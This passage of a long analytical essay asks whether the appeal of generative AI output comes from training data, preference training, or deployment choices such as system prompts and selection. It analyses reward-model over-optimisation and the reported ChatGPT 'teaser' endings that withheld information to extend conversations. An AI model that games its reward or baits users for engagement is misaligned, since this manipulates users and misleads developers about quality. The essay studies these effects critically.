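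Other results suggest that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a modified objective solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained one solved, though three problems is a small sample. Both of those models assigned very low probability to the 15 correct solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a partly trained model without first training it on worked solutions, and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers suggest that other studies found no widening because their models had already been trained on solutions to the same questions.

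The disagreement is partly about how many attempts the base model should get before a solution counts as new. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of solving it within 64 attempts and a 23% chance within 256, so studies that allow different numbers of attempts could classify the same solution differently. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that sets out both sides, describes a formal result that methods of this family make no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. This limit doesn't restrict a song generator much, because its base model will sometimes write a catchy chorus by luck, which is enough for training to start.

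### Why the songs alone cannot settle it

Suppose that a developer never trains on anyone's reaction to the model's output, and instead gives each recording x a weight w(x). With D(x) for the unweighted training distribution, a perfect imitator of the weighted data will have

q(x) ∝ D(x) × w(x)

Another developer trains a perfect imitator of the unweighted data, uses it as the reference model, and applies preference training with the reward r(x) = β ln w(x). Since exp(ln w(x)) is just w(x), the result is

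p*(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(β ln w(x) / β) = D(x) × w(x)

The two models are identical. No listening test, however large, could show which developer had trained on people's choices between generated songs.

In the earlier example, weighting by plays raised the share of catchy songs from 10% to 60%. This changes the odds of a catchy song from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. The natural logarithm of 13.5 is 2.6, so a reward gap of about 2.6β between catchy and ordinary songs would have the same effect. The divergence is 0.75 nats.

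The strength of preference this requires depends on β. At β = 1 the gap is 2.6, and under the Bradley-Terry formula listeners would pick the catchy song in 93% of comparisons. At β = 0.1 the gap is 0.26, and they would pick it in 56%. A preference that many listeners would barely notice could therefore turn a model that rarely writes catchy songs into one that usually does. We can also infer very little about how much people prefer catchy songs from the fact that 60% of a model's songs are catchy.

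The two methods differ once the model's output contains something the recordings don't, as with the slurred consonants, which a reward can penalise directly. A song feature found in no human recording could therefore be evidence of preference training. But it could also be an ordinary error of the base model, and an outsider would need access to that model to tell which.

Preference training and training by prediction can also overlap. A developer can generate songs, keep those that people rate highly, and train the model to imitate them by ordinary prediction. This still counts as preference training because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, it approximates a target distribution concentrated on high-reward outputs, much as penalised reinforcement learning does.

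### Loss of variety

Preference training often makes a model's outputs more alike, a change known as mode collapse. The page *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the "Midjourney look" of some generated images as an example, and notes that the loss of variety is hard to see in casual use because it only shows across many outputs. Someone who generates one song may hear an unusually good one, and would need to hear a few dozen to notice that they all build to the chorus in the same way.

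The target formula predicts this loss of variety when β is low. In the three-clip example at β = 0.25, 95% of the output is one kind of clip. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better optimisation would not restore variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only resisting that pressure. Yet preference training can sometimes increase variety. In the same example at β = 1, the three kinds of clip are more evenly distributed than in the reference model.

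Raters may also contribute. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text for reasons unrelated to its quality. They model a response's reward as its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x)^γ × exp(true reward / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which makes the reference model's most likely outputs even more likely, as a low sampling temperature does. If all three kinds of clip are equally good, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.25, plain clips, the most common kind, rise from 60% to 90% of the output, and catchy ones fall from 10% to about 0.3%. The earlier example had the same β and a similar loss of variety, but there catchy clips came to dominate the output. A narrow range of songs therefore doesn't show that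 training moved the model toward what people most enjoy.

To estimate α, the researchers compared 6,874 pairs of chatbot responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. The more predictable response tended to be rated more helpful, giving estimates of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure predictability. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and predictable text may be rated higher partly because it is clearer. The researchers also measured predictability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole response, so the 90% figure is only an illustration. Still, a bias of this kind would make the data and training explanations harder to separate, because raters would be rewarding the model for resembling the most typical part of its data.

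Some of the variety missing from a model's answers to ordinary requests survives, and users can get it by asking differently. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a prompt that asks for five responses with their probabilities, instead of the usual single response. By the paper's own measure, this recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When people rated how different the jokes in a pair were, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

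Another rival account does not involve reinforcement learning. Users of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, noticed that its answers were oddly uniform and that it often gave 97 when asked for a random number. Many blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it later emerged that OpenAI had trained the model to imitate highly rated samples. The company released few details, and some observers suspected that too many passes over the same examples had caused the narrowing. This case weakens the claim that reinforcement learning in particular is responsible. It is less damaging to the training explanation, because imitating highly rated samples has much the same target as reinforcement learning, and each further round of selection and imitation has an effect like lowering β again.

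The content of the examples also matters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used for one open model's later training. It also cites a study in which supervised training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. Olmo 3 is a family of language models whose developers publish every stage of training. Two branches went through the same sequence of methods with different data, and they lost different amounts of variety. Measuring how much of a loss came from people's preferences would therefore require separating the effect of their choices from the effect of the examples the developer supplied alongside them.

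### Over-optimisation

A further danger arises if the reward model is wrong about the repeated hook. Suppose it scores the hook 6 when listeners would give it 0, but scores the other clips accurately.

| | Share of repeated hooks | Reward model's average score | Listeners' average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.02% | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
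| β = 0.5 | 2% | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.2 |
| β = 0.25 | 99% | 5.95 | 0.02 | 13.6 |

Mild training helps because the good clips are far more common than the flawed one. Stronger training makes the error dominate, but a developer who watched only the reward model's score would think the last model was easily the best. This is over-optimisation, or raising a reward model's score past the point where the quality it is meant to measure stops improving. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Over-optimisation comes from relying too heavily on an imperfect signal.

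The signal is bound to be imperfect, since human raters often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Lambert describes an experiment that split a set of choices in half and trained a reward model on each half. One reward model guided the language model's training, and the other was used only to check the results. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first no longer meant higher scores from the second. This check was fairly easy to pass, because both reward models learned from the same kind of raters and could share their blind spots.

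*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect systematically, with a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The researchers described how the gold score depends on the KL divergence, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning used more divergence to reach the same stage of improvement or decline. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

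score = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

Here a and b depend on the reward model's size and its training data. If a = 2 and b = 1, the score peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 nats and returns to its starting level at about 55. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and those held to a smaller divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

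Sources disagree on whether the KL penalty helps. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. In the 2022 experiments, a penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. If that holds generally, the penalty protects quality mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point, and stopping training early would work about as well.

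More data helps slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that attainable performance grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Past a certain point, only more comparisons can raise performance, and they count only through their logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%. These experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, and real listeners may be less consistent than that model.

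The training data can explain a high share of catchy songs more easily than it can explain over-optimisation. A developer who used a flawed scorer to weight the training recordings could also promote the wrong ones, but somebody would still have made and released them. Training on the model's own output can promote clips that nobody would have released, if the reward model scores them highly. If a generator's songs kept rising on its developer's internal score while listeners liked them less, that would be good evidence that training on that score had changed what the model produces.

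## The case that prompts, products and users add the engagement

A company can change how a chatbot behaves without retraining it, by rewriting the system prompt. These instructions influence the whole reply, but users see only the reply. If the company has added a line about keeping conversations going, a model with no tendency of its own to do so will appear to have one.

Selection can create the same impression without any instructions. When someone makes ten songs and shares only the best one, the generator seems better to their friends than it is, and a feed that promotes the most popular shared songs strengthens the effect. The strongest version of the deployment explanation is that instructions and selection could produce all the extra appeal that people attribute to training on users' reactions.

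### Instructions that users don't see

System prompts can have large effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed ChatGPT's sudden flattery that April on a system message with "unintended behavior effects". Willison also describes a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI made in July 2025 with only a system prompt, which included an instruction to "keep the session moving".

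A song app might similarly expand "a song about my class" into "upbeat pop, catchy chorus, radio-ready" before the generator receives the request. Classifier-free guidance would then exaggerate the effect of the added words. The student in Arizona used ChatGPT as well as Suno, so ChatGPT may have chosen some of the style words for the class song.

### Teasers in ChatGPT's answers

In early March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers had begun to end like clickbait. MediaCat UK quotes a reply from a Reddit discussion of 7 March, in which ChatGPT mentioned "one very specific mistake" stylists make with a haircut but didn't say what it was. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collected other examples, including an offer to reveal the one thing doctors never think to check. Some people suspected that reinforcement learning had taught the models to do this.

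*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* argues that a change of system prompt was the more likely cause of the teasers. It is a personal post by someone about to join Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The author asked several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without a system prompt, "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced a teaser on the ChatGPT site. None of the 450 answers contained one.

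The author then gave eight models from three companies a random subset of questions from Alpaca Eval, a standard set of requests to chatbots, again with no system prompt. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the 864 answers into three groups: plain answers or requests for clarification, unprompted offers of further work, and engagement bait. It labelled three answers as bait, but the author reread them and decided that none of them were.

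A count of zero is compatible with a low but real rate. If a model produces bait with probability p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 0.7% for the 450 answers about raking and 0.35% for the 864 others. Even if GPT-5 mini was right about its three cases, the second bound would rise only to about 0.9%. For individual models the evidence is thinner, as these figures from the second test show:

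| Model | Answers | Upper bound on bait | Unprompted offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 4.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 6.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 8.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 126 | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 1.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 1.5% | 70.6% |

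GPT-5.3-chat matters most here because it is apparently the model behind many of the complaints. Ticong reports in *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* that OpenAI offers ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant to programmers under the name gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Its 126 clean answers are consistent with a bait rate of 2%, but not with the near-constant teasers that some users described.

It is less certain that these models had no system prompt. Willison reports a leaked text suggesting that OpenAI gives GPT-5 a hidden prompt even when programmers supply none. He couldn't confirm the leak, but when he asked GPT-5 about a setting named in similar leaked prompts, it gave the setting's current value as about 3 out of 10. If OpenAI treats its later models the same way, the study compared ChatGPT's prompt with a shorter one.

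The author also never varied the prompt, which is a bigger gap. The obvious test is to give the same models ChatGPT's own system prompt and see whether the teasers return, but nobody seems to have published it. Without that test, the zeros show only that something about the ChatGPT product mattered. It could be the system prompt, or it could be the personal details and earlier conversations that ChatGPT gives its models, which the single questions in Alpaca Eval lack.

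### When the teasers came and went

The author also argues from timing. The raking question still produced teasers on the ChatGPT site on 16 March but no longer did on 17 March. Based on Twitter posts, the author thought the behaviour had started in several models at once a few days earlier and then stopped in all of them. Models can share a system prompt but have separate weights, so a simultaneous change would suggest that the prompt was the cause.

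The author calls this dating speculative, and press reports don't fit it well. The Reddit discussion took place on 7 March. Most of the users in elDiarioAR's article linked the teasers to GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI had released on 3 March, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?* links them to GPT-5.4 Thinking as well. If the behaviour began with new models, their weights were also new, and OpenAI could have trained both models in ways that encouraged it.

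OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* list an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March, and TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* quotes the announcement that it "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses". The date matches the author's observation, but the notes give no cause and name only one model, whereas the author saw a change in several. The notes label a 22 January change as a system prompt update but not the March one, so OpenAI may have altered the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced the model, credits user feedback and promises fewer "unnecessary dead ends". This probably refers to refusals, but training against dead ends could conceivably make a model less likely to let a conversation end.

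This update is another problem for the study, because the post gives no date for its runs without a system prompt. If the update also reached the version for programmers and the author tested that version afterwards, the clean answers from GPT-5.3-chat would show only that the repaired model doesn't tease.

### Prompts that hold a habit back

The leaked prompts give little support to the simplest version of the explanation, that OpenAI told its models to write teasers. A documentation page titled *GPT-5.3 Instant* prints an unconfirmed excerpt of ChatGPT's prompt, dated 4 March, that tells the model to "ask follow-up questions only when appropriate". TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) describes an alleged earlier prompt that banned phrases such as "if you want, I can".

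If these texts are genuine, OpenAI was using its prompts to suppress a habit that its models already had. Removing such a ban would make the habit appear on the same day in every model that shared the prompt, which to an outsider would look just like a new instruction taking effect. A discouraged habit might also change form, though this is only a guess. A model that tends to end on an offer, and has instructions to ask fewer questions, could turn its offers into statements about what it might reveal next. That would fit PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026), whose writer was relieved on 11 March to find that the follow-up questions had gone, while other users were complaining about teasers.

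Users who told ChatGPT to stop ending its answers with offers had limited success. When TechRadar's AI editor told it to end its answers cleanly, the offers became rarer but didn't disappear. A user quoted by elDiarioAR asked it to stop and got a profuse apology, followed by another teaser. This suggests that the model itself has a fairly strong tendency to add them, but models often give a company's instructions priority over a user's, so a strongly worded system prompt could have the same effect.

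OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a case in which a prompt was only part of the cause. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and a later model mentioned such creatures even more. The habit was especially common in conversations with users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. OpenAI says this prompt "partially explained" the habit, so training may explain the rest.

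Joint causes like this make it hard to say how much each contributed. Suppose one model writes teasers in 30% of its answers under a certain prompt and never without it, while another model, trained differently, never writes them under either condition. Someone who compared the first model's answers with and without the prompt would attribute the whole 30% to the prompt, while someone who compared the two models under that prompt would attribute it to training. Both would be right about their own comparison. The engagement-bait study acknowledges that reinforcement learning may have left the models easy to trigger. So even if every clean answer came from an unrepaired model, the study would show that training wasn't enough to cause the teasers, but not whether it was necessary.

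### Whether an offer is help or a bid for another turn

The same models did make unprompted offers, in 6.3% of answers for Gemini 3 Flash and up to 70.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. The requests contained no system prompt, so deployment does not easily explain differences this large unless hidden prompts caused them. The differences probably come from some form of training, which could as easily be imitation of example answers as training on people's choices.

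A chatbot's offer to explain more can be helpful. Someone who asks how to rake a yard may welcome an offer to explain composting, and a short answer followed by an offer wastes less of their time than a long answer that covers everything. But every accepted offer adds a turn to the conversation, so a developer who counted only turns could not tell helpful offers from manipulative ones.

In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, ChatGPT gave a complete explanation of heart valve replacement, then offered to explain the survival rates and to list famous people who'd had the operation, adding "there are quite a few". A patient might well need the survival rates, but the offer to list celebrities is harder to defend. The writer became curious about the celebrities, and was convinced that such offers weren't really about being helpful.

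A reasonable test is whether the offer gives the user enough information to decide whether to accept it. "I can convert these measurements to metric" passes, but "There's one mistake that ruins it" fails because the user has to continue to find out whether continuing was worthwhile. The mistake probably belonged in the answer anyway, and there may not even be a particular mistake. One user in elDiarioAR's article resent the same message several times to find out the promised trick and got a different trick each time, which suggests that the model had learned the form of a teaser and filled in the content only when asked.

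The boundary between offers and bait also affects the study's main result. OpenAI's examples of the phrasing it wanted to reduce include "If you want…", which begins many ordinary offers. GPT-5 mini may have classified such sentences as offers, not bait. If so, the models tested without a system prompt could have used this phrasing often, and the zeros would apply only to more blatant teasers.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT". Even if this is sincere, a developer who rewards answers that users rate as thorough might get more offers of further help without intending to, and a badly worded prompt might turn those offers into teasers.

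### Keeping the best of several songs

Selecting among a model's outputs requires no instructions to the model and doesn't change its weights. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, and either a reward model or a person can do the scoring.

Give each song a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's songs that score below it. A new song is equally likely to land at any rank, so the chance that all n songs land below u is uⁿ. The best song's rank therefore has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and its average is

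∫ u × n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1)

Keeping the better of two songs gives, on average, a song at the 67th percentile of the model's output. The same density also gives the divergence of the kept songs from all the songs that the model makes:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this formula as a bound and proves that best-of-n selection raises the average reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that when a model has few distinct outputs, the true divergence can level off below the formula's value as n grows. In the example with three kinds of clip, the divergence can't exceed 2.3 nats, its value when every kept clip is catchy. Two songs are almost never identical, so the formula should be close to exact for songs.

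The gains in this table assume that scores follow a bell curve:

| Songs generated | Average percentile of the best | Gain in standard deviations | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 67th | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80th | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 91st | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 99th | 2.51 | 3.62 |

The first few extra songs help most. Going from one song to four gains about one standard deviation, and gaining another 1.5 standard deviations takes 96 more songs.

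Selection also comes close to the best that preference training could achieve. Under the same bell-curve assumption, keeping the better of two songs gains 0.56 standard deviations, and keeping the best of ten gains 1.54. At the same divergences, the optimum of the training objective gains √(2 × KL) standard deviations, or 0.62 and 1.67, so selection gains about nine tenths as much. In the three-clip example, keeping the best of four raises the share of catchy clips from 10% to 34%, the same as preference training at β = 1. Keeping the best of 30 raises it to 96%, about the same as at β = 0.25. Somebody who heard only the kept clips could easily conclude that the developer had trained the model on listeners' choices.

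Users of song generators can select this way with almost no effort, especially on Suno, which makes two versions for each request. If a user generates 20 songs and publishes their favourite, that song will be, on average, at the 95th percentile by the user's own taste. The audience benefits less if its taste differs. If the user's scores and the audience's correlate at 0.5, the audience gets half the gain. The best of ten songs, for example, would be 0.77 standard deviations above average for the audience, compared with 1.54 for the user.

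A user choosing which of a hundred generated three-minute songs to publish would need five hours to hear them all, so they will probably judge most of them by their openings. The published songs would then tend to start with a strong hook, even if the model wrote such openings no more often than human musicians do.

### What feeds add

A feed selects again from songs that users have already selected. Suppose that 1,000 people each generate ten songs and publish their favourite, and the feed puts one of these at the top. If everyone shares the same taste, the top song is the best of all 10,000. Its divergence from the model's ordinary output is about 8.2 nats. The other 9,999 songs, which might have given a fairer idea of the generator, go unheard or appear lower in the feed.

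The feed usually scores songs by different criteria than their makers do. The makers may care about the words or a private joke, while the feed may rank by clicks, likes or listening time. Ranking by listening time would literally add engagement, even if the model stayed the same and the makers didn't intend it.

Listeners add a further round of selection when they choose what to replay. Suppose a base model generated the earlier corpus of 100 songs, in which 10 catchy songs received 60% of the plays. The model would write catchy songs only 10% of the time, but from plays alone we couldn't distinguish it from a model that had learned to write them 60% of the time.

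The best-known examples of generated music have all been through this kind of selection. Sienna Rose, the apparently AI-generated singer, became known because of her large audience on Spotify, and the same generator may have made thousands of songs that nobody listened to all the way through. The instructor's account of the class song was also selected, since people rarely write essays about songs they have forgotten.

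The same caution applies to screenshots of chatbots. Tom's Guide reports that ChatGPT received nearly 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. At a teaser rate of 0.35%, which the test of 864 answers could not rule out, it would produce more than 8 million teasers a day, so users could post many screenshots even if teasers were rare. The TechRadar writer's complaint is stronger evidence than a screenshot because he reported offers after almost every answer.

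Users gain less from choosing among a model's outputs when those outputs are alike. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so if a model's songs vary half as much in appeal, choosing among them helps half as much. Preference training that narrows a model's output can therefore raise the quality of a typical song while reducing the benefit of generating ten. Selection by the user also can't improve a first attempt. If people who heard only the first song from each of their requests still couldn't stop playing it, most of the appeal would have to come from the model, the prompt, or their own connection to the subject.

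## Preference and engagement as different training targets

Preference training mostly relies on stated preferences, such as listeners' choices between two clips. Whether the trained model's songs also hold people's attention depends on how often listeners pick songs they would play again.

The formula for the optimum of preference training makes this link precise. Let e(x) be the engagement that an output x receives, r(x) its preference reward, and λ = 1/β. The optimal model's average engagement is

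average e = Σ p₀(x) e(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Differentiating with respect to λ gives

d(average e)/dλ = average(e × r) − average(e) × average(r) = Cov(e, r)

If the outputs that people prefer tend to be the ones they return to, this covariance is positive, and training on preference raises engagement even though nobody measured it. When rewards and engagement jointly follow a bell curve, the gain in standard deviations is

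engagement gain = ρ × √(2 × KL)

where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, preference rises by one standard deviation. Engagement rises by 0.6 if ρ is 0.6, but by only 0.07 if ρ is 0.07.

The relevant covariance between preference and engagement is across the model's own outputs for the same prompt, and it can change during training. For example, when many of a music model's songs lack a clear hook, listeners may both prefer and replay the songs that have one. Once nearly every song has a hook, they might prefer the better-mixed songs but replay the more repetitive ones.

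### Preference scores and likes

The evidence for a very low correlation comes from companies' pictures on Twitter. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, collected 168 million tweets from 10,135 company accounts. After filtering, their dataset, EngagingImageNet, has 837,532 samples from 592 accounts, covering 2018 to 2023. They rescaled likes within each account to run from 0 to 100, so that brands with huge followings wouldn't dominate, and compared the rescaled likes with the scores that existing models gave the images.

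The last column of this table converts each correlation, ρ, into the share of random pairs that the scorer should put in the right order. The conversion uses the formula for normal distributions, 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and so assumes the data are normally distributed.

| Scorer | What it learned from | Correlation with likes | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Annotators' comparisons | 0.03 | 51% |
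| CLIP score | Matching images to text | 0.04 | 51% |
| Aesthetic score | Data on how attractive images look | 0.07 | 52% |
| PickScore | Choices by people generating images | 0.07 | 52% |
| Human Preference Score | Choices by people generating images | 0.07 | 52% |
| EngageNet | Likes on company tweets | 0.62 | 71% |

The researchers trained their own model, EngageNet, to predict likes. They attribute the gap partly to a difference between creators and viewers. PickScore and Human Preference Score were trained on people's choices among images they had asked for. Someone who requests a dragon will judge whether it is the dragon they had in mind, but someone scrolling past a furniture company's photo of a sofa has no request to judge it against.

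This is plausible, but the comparison also favoured EngageNet in ways that have little to do with taste. EngageNet received the company's name and the posting date along with the image, and without them its correlation fell to 0.45. Rescaling likes within an account doesn't remove the effect of time, because a brand whose following grew will tend to get more likes on later posts, whatever they show. The researchers also chose their test samples at random, which may have helped EngageNet. All the images in a tweet share its likes, and if one was in the training set and another in the test set, the company and date could have been enough to identify the tweet.

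The preference scorers also weren't trained for this task. Developers train such models on choices between images for the same prompt, which doesn't determine whether a photo of a sofa should score higher than a photo of a handbag. Suppose a scorer ranked images of any one subject perfectly by likes, but its scores also varied between subjects for unrelated reasons, with four times the standard deviation. Its overall correlation with likes would be at most 1/√(1 + 4²), or 0.24. Company pictures are also fairly uniform in quality. The highly liked ones had an average aesthetic score of 4.99 and the little-liked ones 4.88, so a model that is good at telling attractive pictures from ugly ones had little difference to detect.

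Even so, these objections probably don't account for the whole difference between 0.07 and 0.45. When Khurana and colleagues trained a version of EngageNet on random numbers instead of likes, its correlation with real likes was only 0.06. They also adapted EngageNet to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, using 15,000 images. Its correlation with favourites per view was 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the same kind of model without the Twitter training. EngageNet had apparently learned something about what attracts viewers that carried over to other people's photographs.

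### Reused images on Picsart

An older study controlled for more of these differences. *Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan et al., 2024) used data from Picsart, an image-editing platform where users can edit each other's images, and treated this reuse as a sign of popularity. It paired images generated from the same prompt, one popular and one that many people had seen but nobody had reused. Popular images were either among the most reused on the platform or had been reused by one of its leading artists. All the images appeared under the same public Picsart profile, so a creator's following could not explain the difference in popularity.

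On these pairs, the researchers' own model, trained on reuse, picked the popular image 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for PickScore, 60.5% for ImageReward and 59.4% for a newer version of Human Preference Score. PickScore's lead over chance was nearly two thirds as large as that of the model trained on reuse, so the gap between the two was much smaller than on Twitter.

The Picsart test was easier in one respect, since it compared very popular images with complete failures. Its audience was also unusual. People who reuse an image are making something themselves, so their taste may be close to that of the creators who supplied PickScore's data. That would fit Khurana and colleagues' explanation of the Twitter result. The overlap between preference and engagement may therefore depend a lot on who the audience is and what they do with the content.

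There is some evidence that training a model on either preference or engagement can raise the other. Isajanyan and colleagues scored a million images that Picsart users had generated and took the best and worst for each prompt. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, to imitate both groups, labelling the worst images so that the model could avoid them later. On prompts from outside Picsart, the trained model beat the original in 67.8% of comparisons according to PickScore and 70.6% according to ImageReward, though its images matched their prompts slightly less well. But the training images probably came from Picsart's own generators, and imitating a better generator could raise these scores regardless of which images users had reused.

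The Twitter study contains an example of the reverse, in which preference training raised predicted likes. SDXL-DPO is a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL trained on people's choices between images. Given captions of company images with few likes, it produced images that EngageNet scored at 51.4 on average, nearly 5% higher than the original model's 49.1. This happened even though the preference scorers had hardly predicted likes at all. Part of the reason may be that preference training fixes obvious faults, such as mangled hands, which generated images often have and company photographs don't.

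### Prompts, liked photographs and predicted likes

Khurana and colleagues also tried to make a generator's images more engaging. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and smaller model, and their three methods happen to correspond to the three explanations of appeal.

The first method changed only the prompt. It replaced each caption of a little-liked image with a similar caption from the highly liked images. A living room with a couch and a rug might become a living room with large windows, a couch and a rug. This is a deployment effect, because the generator's weights stay the same.

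The second method trains the generator by ordinary noise prediction on highly liked company images. This training uses no reactions to the generator's own output, so it is a case of a model matching its training data. It is an extreme form of weighting by engagement that gives less-liked images a weight of zero.

The third method trained the generator by reinforcement learning, using the number of likes EngageNet predicted for its images as the reward. This is an example of the training explanation, with engagement as the target.

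The results below are for captions of little-liked images, on EngageNet's scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Predicted likes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 38.8 | |
| Better prompts | 43.8 | +13.0% |
| Training on highly liked images | 43.1 | +11.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted likes | 40.2 | +3.7% |
| Better prompts and training on liked images | 46.6 | +20.3% |
| Better prompts and reinforcement learning | 46.1 | +19.0% |

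Better prompts raised predicted engagement more than any other single method, and reinforcement learning raised it the least. A large rise in predicted engagement therefore doesn't require training on reactions to a model's output. Reinforcement learning might have moved the model further with a longer run or a different penalty, so the result doesn't show that it is a weak method in general.

All these figures come from EngageNet, and no Twitter user saw the generated images. The version used as the judge had also trained on the test images and their likes, which raised its correlation with likes to 0.87, but a model can do well on examples it has seen and still be worse at judging new ones. Reinforcement learning came last even though it should have had an advantage, since its reward came from the same family of models and probably shared the judge's mistakes.

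To compare EngageNet with people, the researchers showed participants pairs of images from three generators that EngageNet had ranked far apart, and asked them to pick the more appealing and engaging one. Participants agreed with EngageNet's ranking 64% of the time. Because a survey choice is a stated preference, this result is better evidence that EngageNet's scores overlap with preference than that they predict likes for generated images.

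Training on highly liked images also lowered the generator's aesthetic score, from 5.20 to 4.81 for captions of highly liked images, while predicted likes rose by 10%. The generator may simply have learned to make its images look like advertisements. Training it on company images with few likes would help test this. If predicted likes rose by as much, the high like counts of the original training images would not explain the increase.

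The same training raised the predicted likes for a low-resolution version of Stable Diffusion XL from 35.1 to 48.3 on the captions of little-liked images. The ordinary version scored 49.1 without this training, so most of the gain may have only made up for the effects of the lower resolution.

### Meta's experiment with advertising text

A more direct test is to show real users the output of two models, only one of which has been trained on engagement, and measure how the users respond. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all current or former Meta employees, report such an experiment at Meta in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

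Meta's Text Generation tool rewrites advertisements. If a bookshop enters two sentences inviting people to visit, the tool suggests several alternatives, which the bookshop can use, edit or ignore. The bookshop can run up to five texts for each ad, and Facebook's delivery system favours the ones that perform best.

Meta first built the tool by training a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to imitate rewrites of existing ads. A larger language model wrote the first set of rewrites, following instructions such as "make actionable", and contractors added more for an improved version. This training did not reward clicks. Meta then trained the improved version further on click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, and called the result AdLlama.

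The reward model needed to learn which text attracts clicks, but an ad's click-through rate also depends on its picture, product and audience. Meta could separate the effect of the text because, before the tool existed, advertisers had often written several texts for the same ad, and Meta had recorded the clicks on each. The researchers paired texts from ads with the same image, title and targeting, and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the resulting pairs, about 7 million in total, as if each pair recorded a person's choice between two texts.

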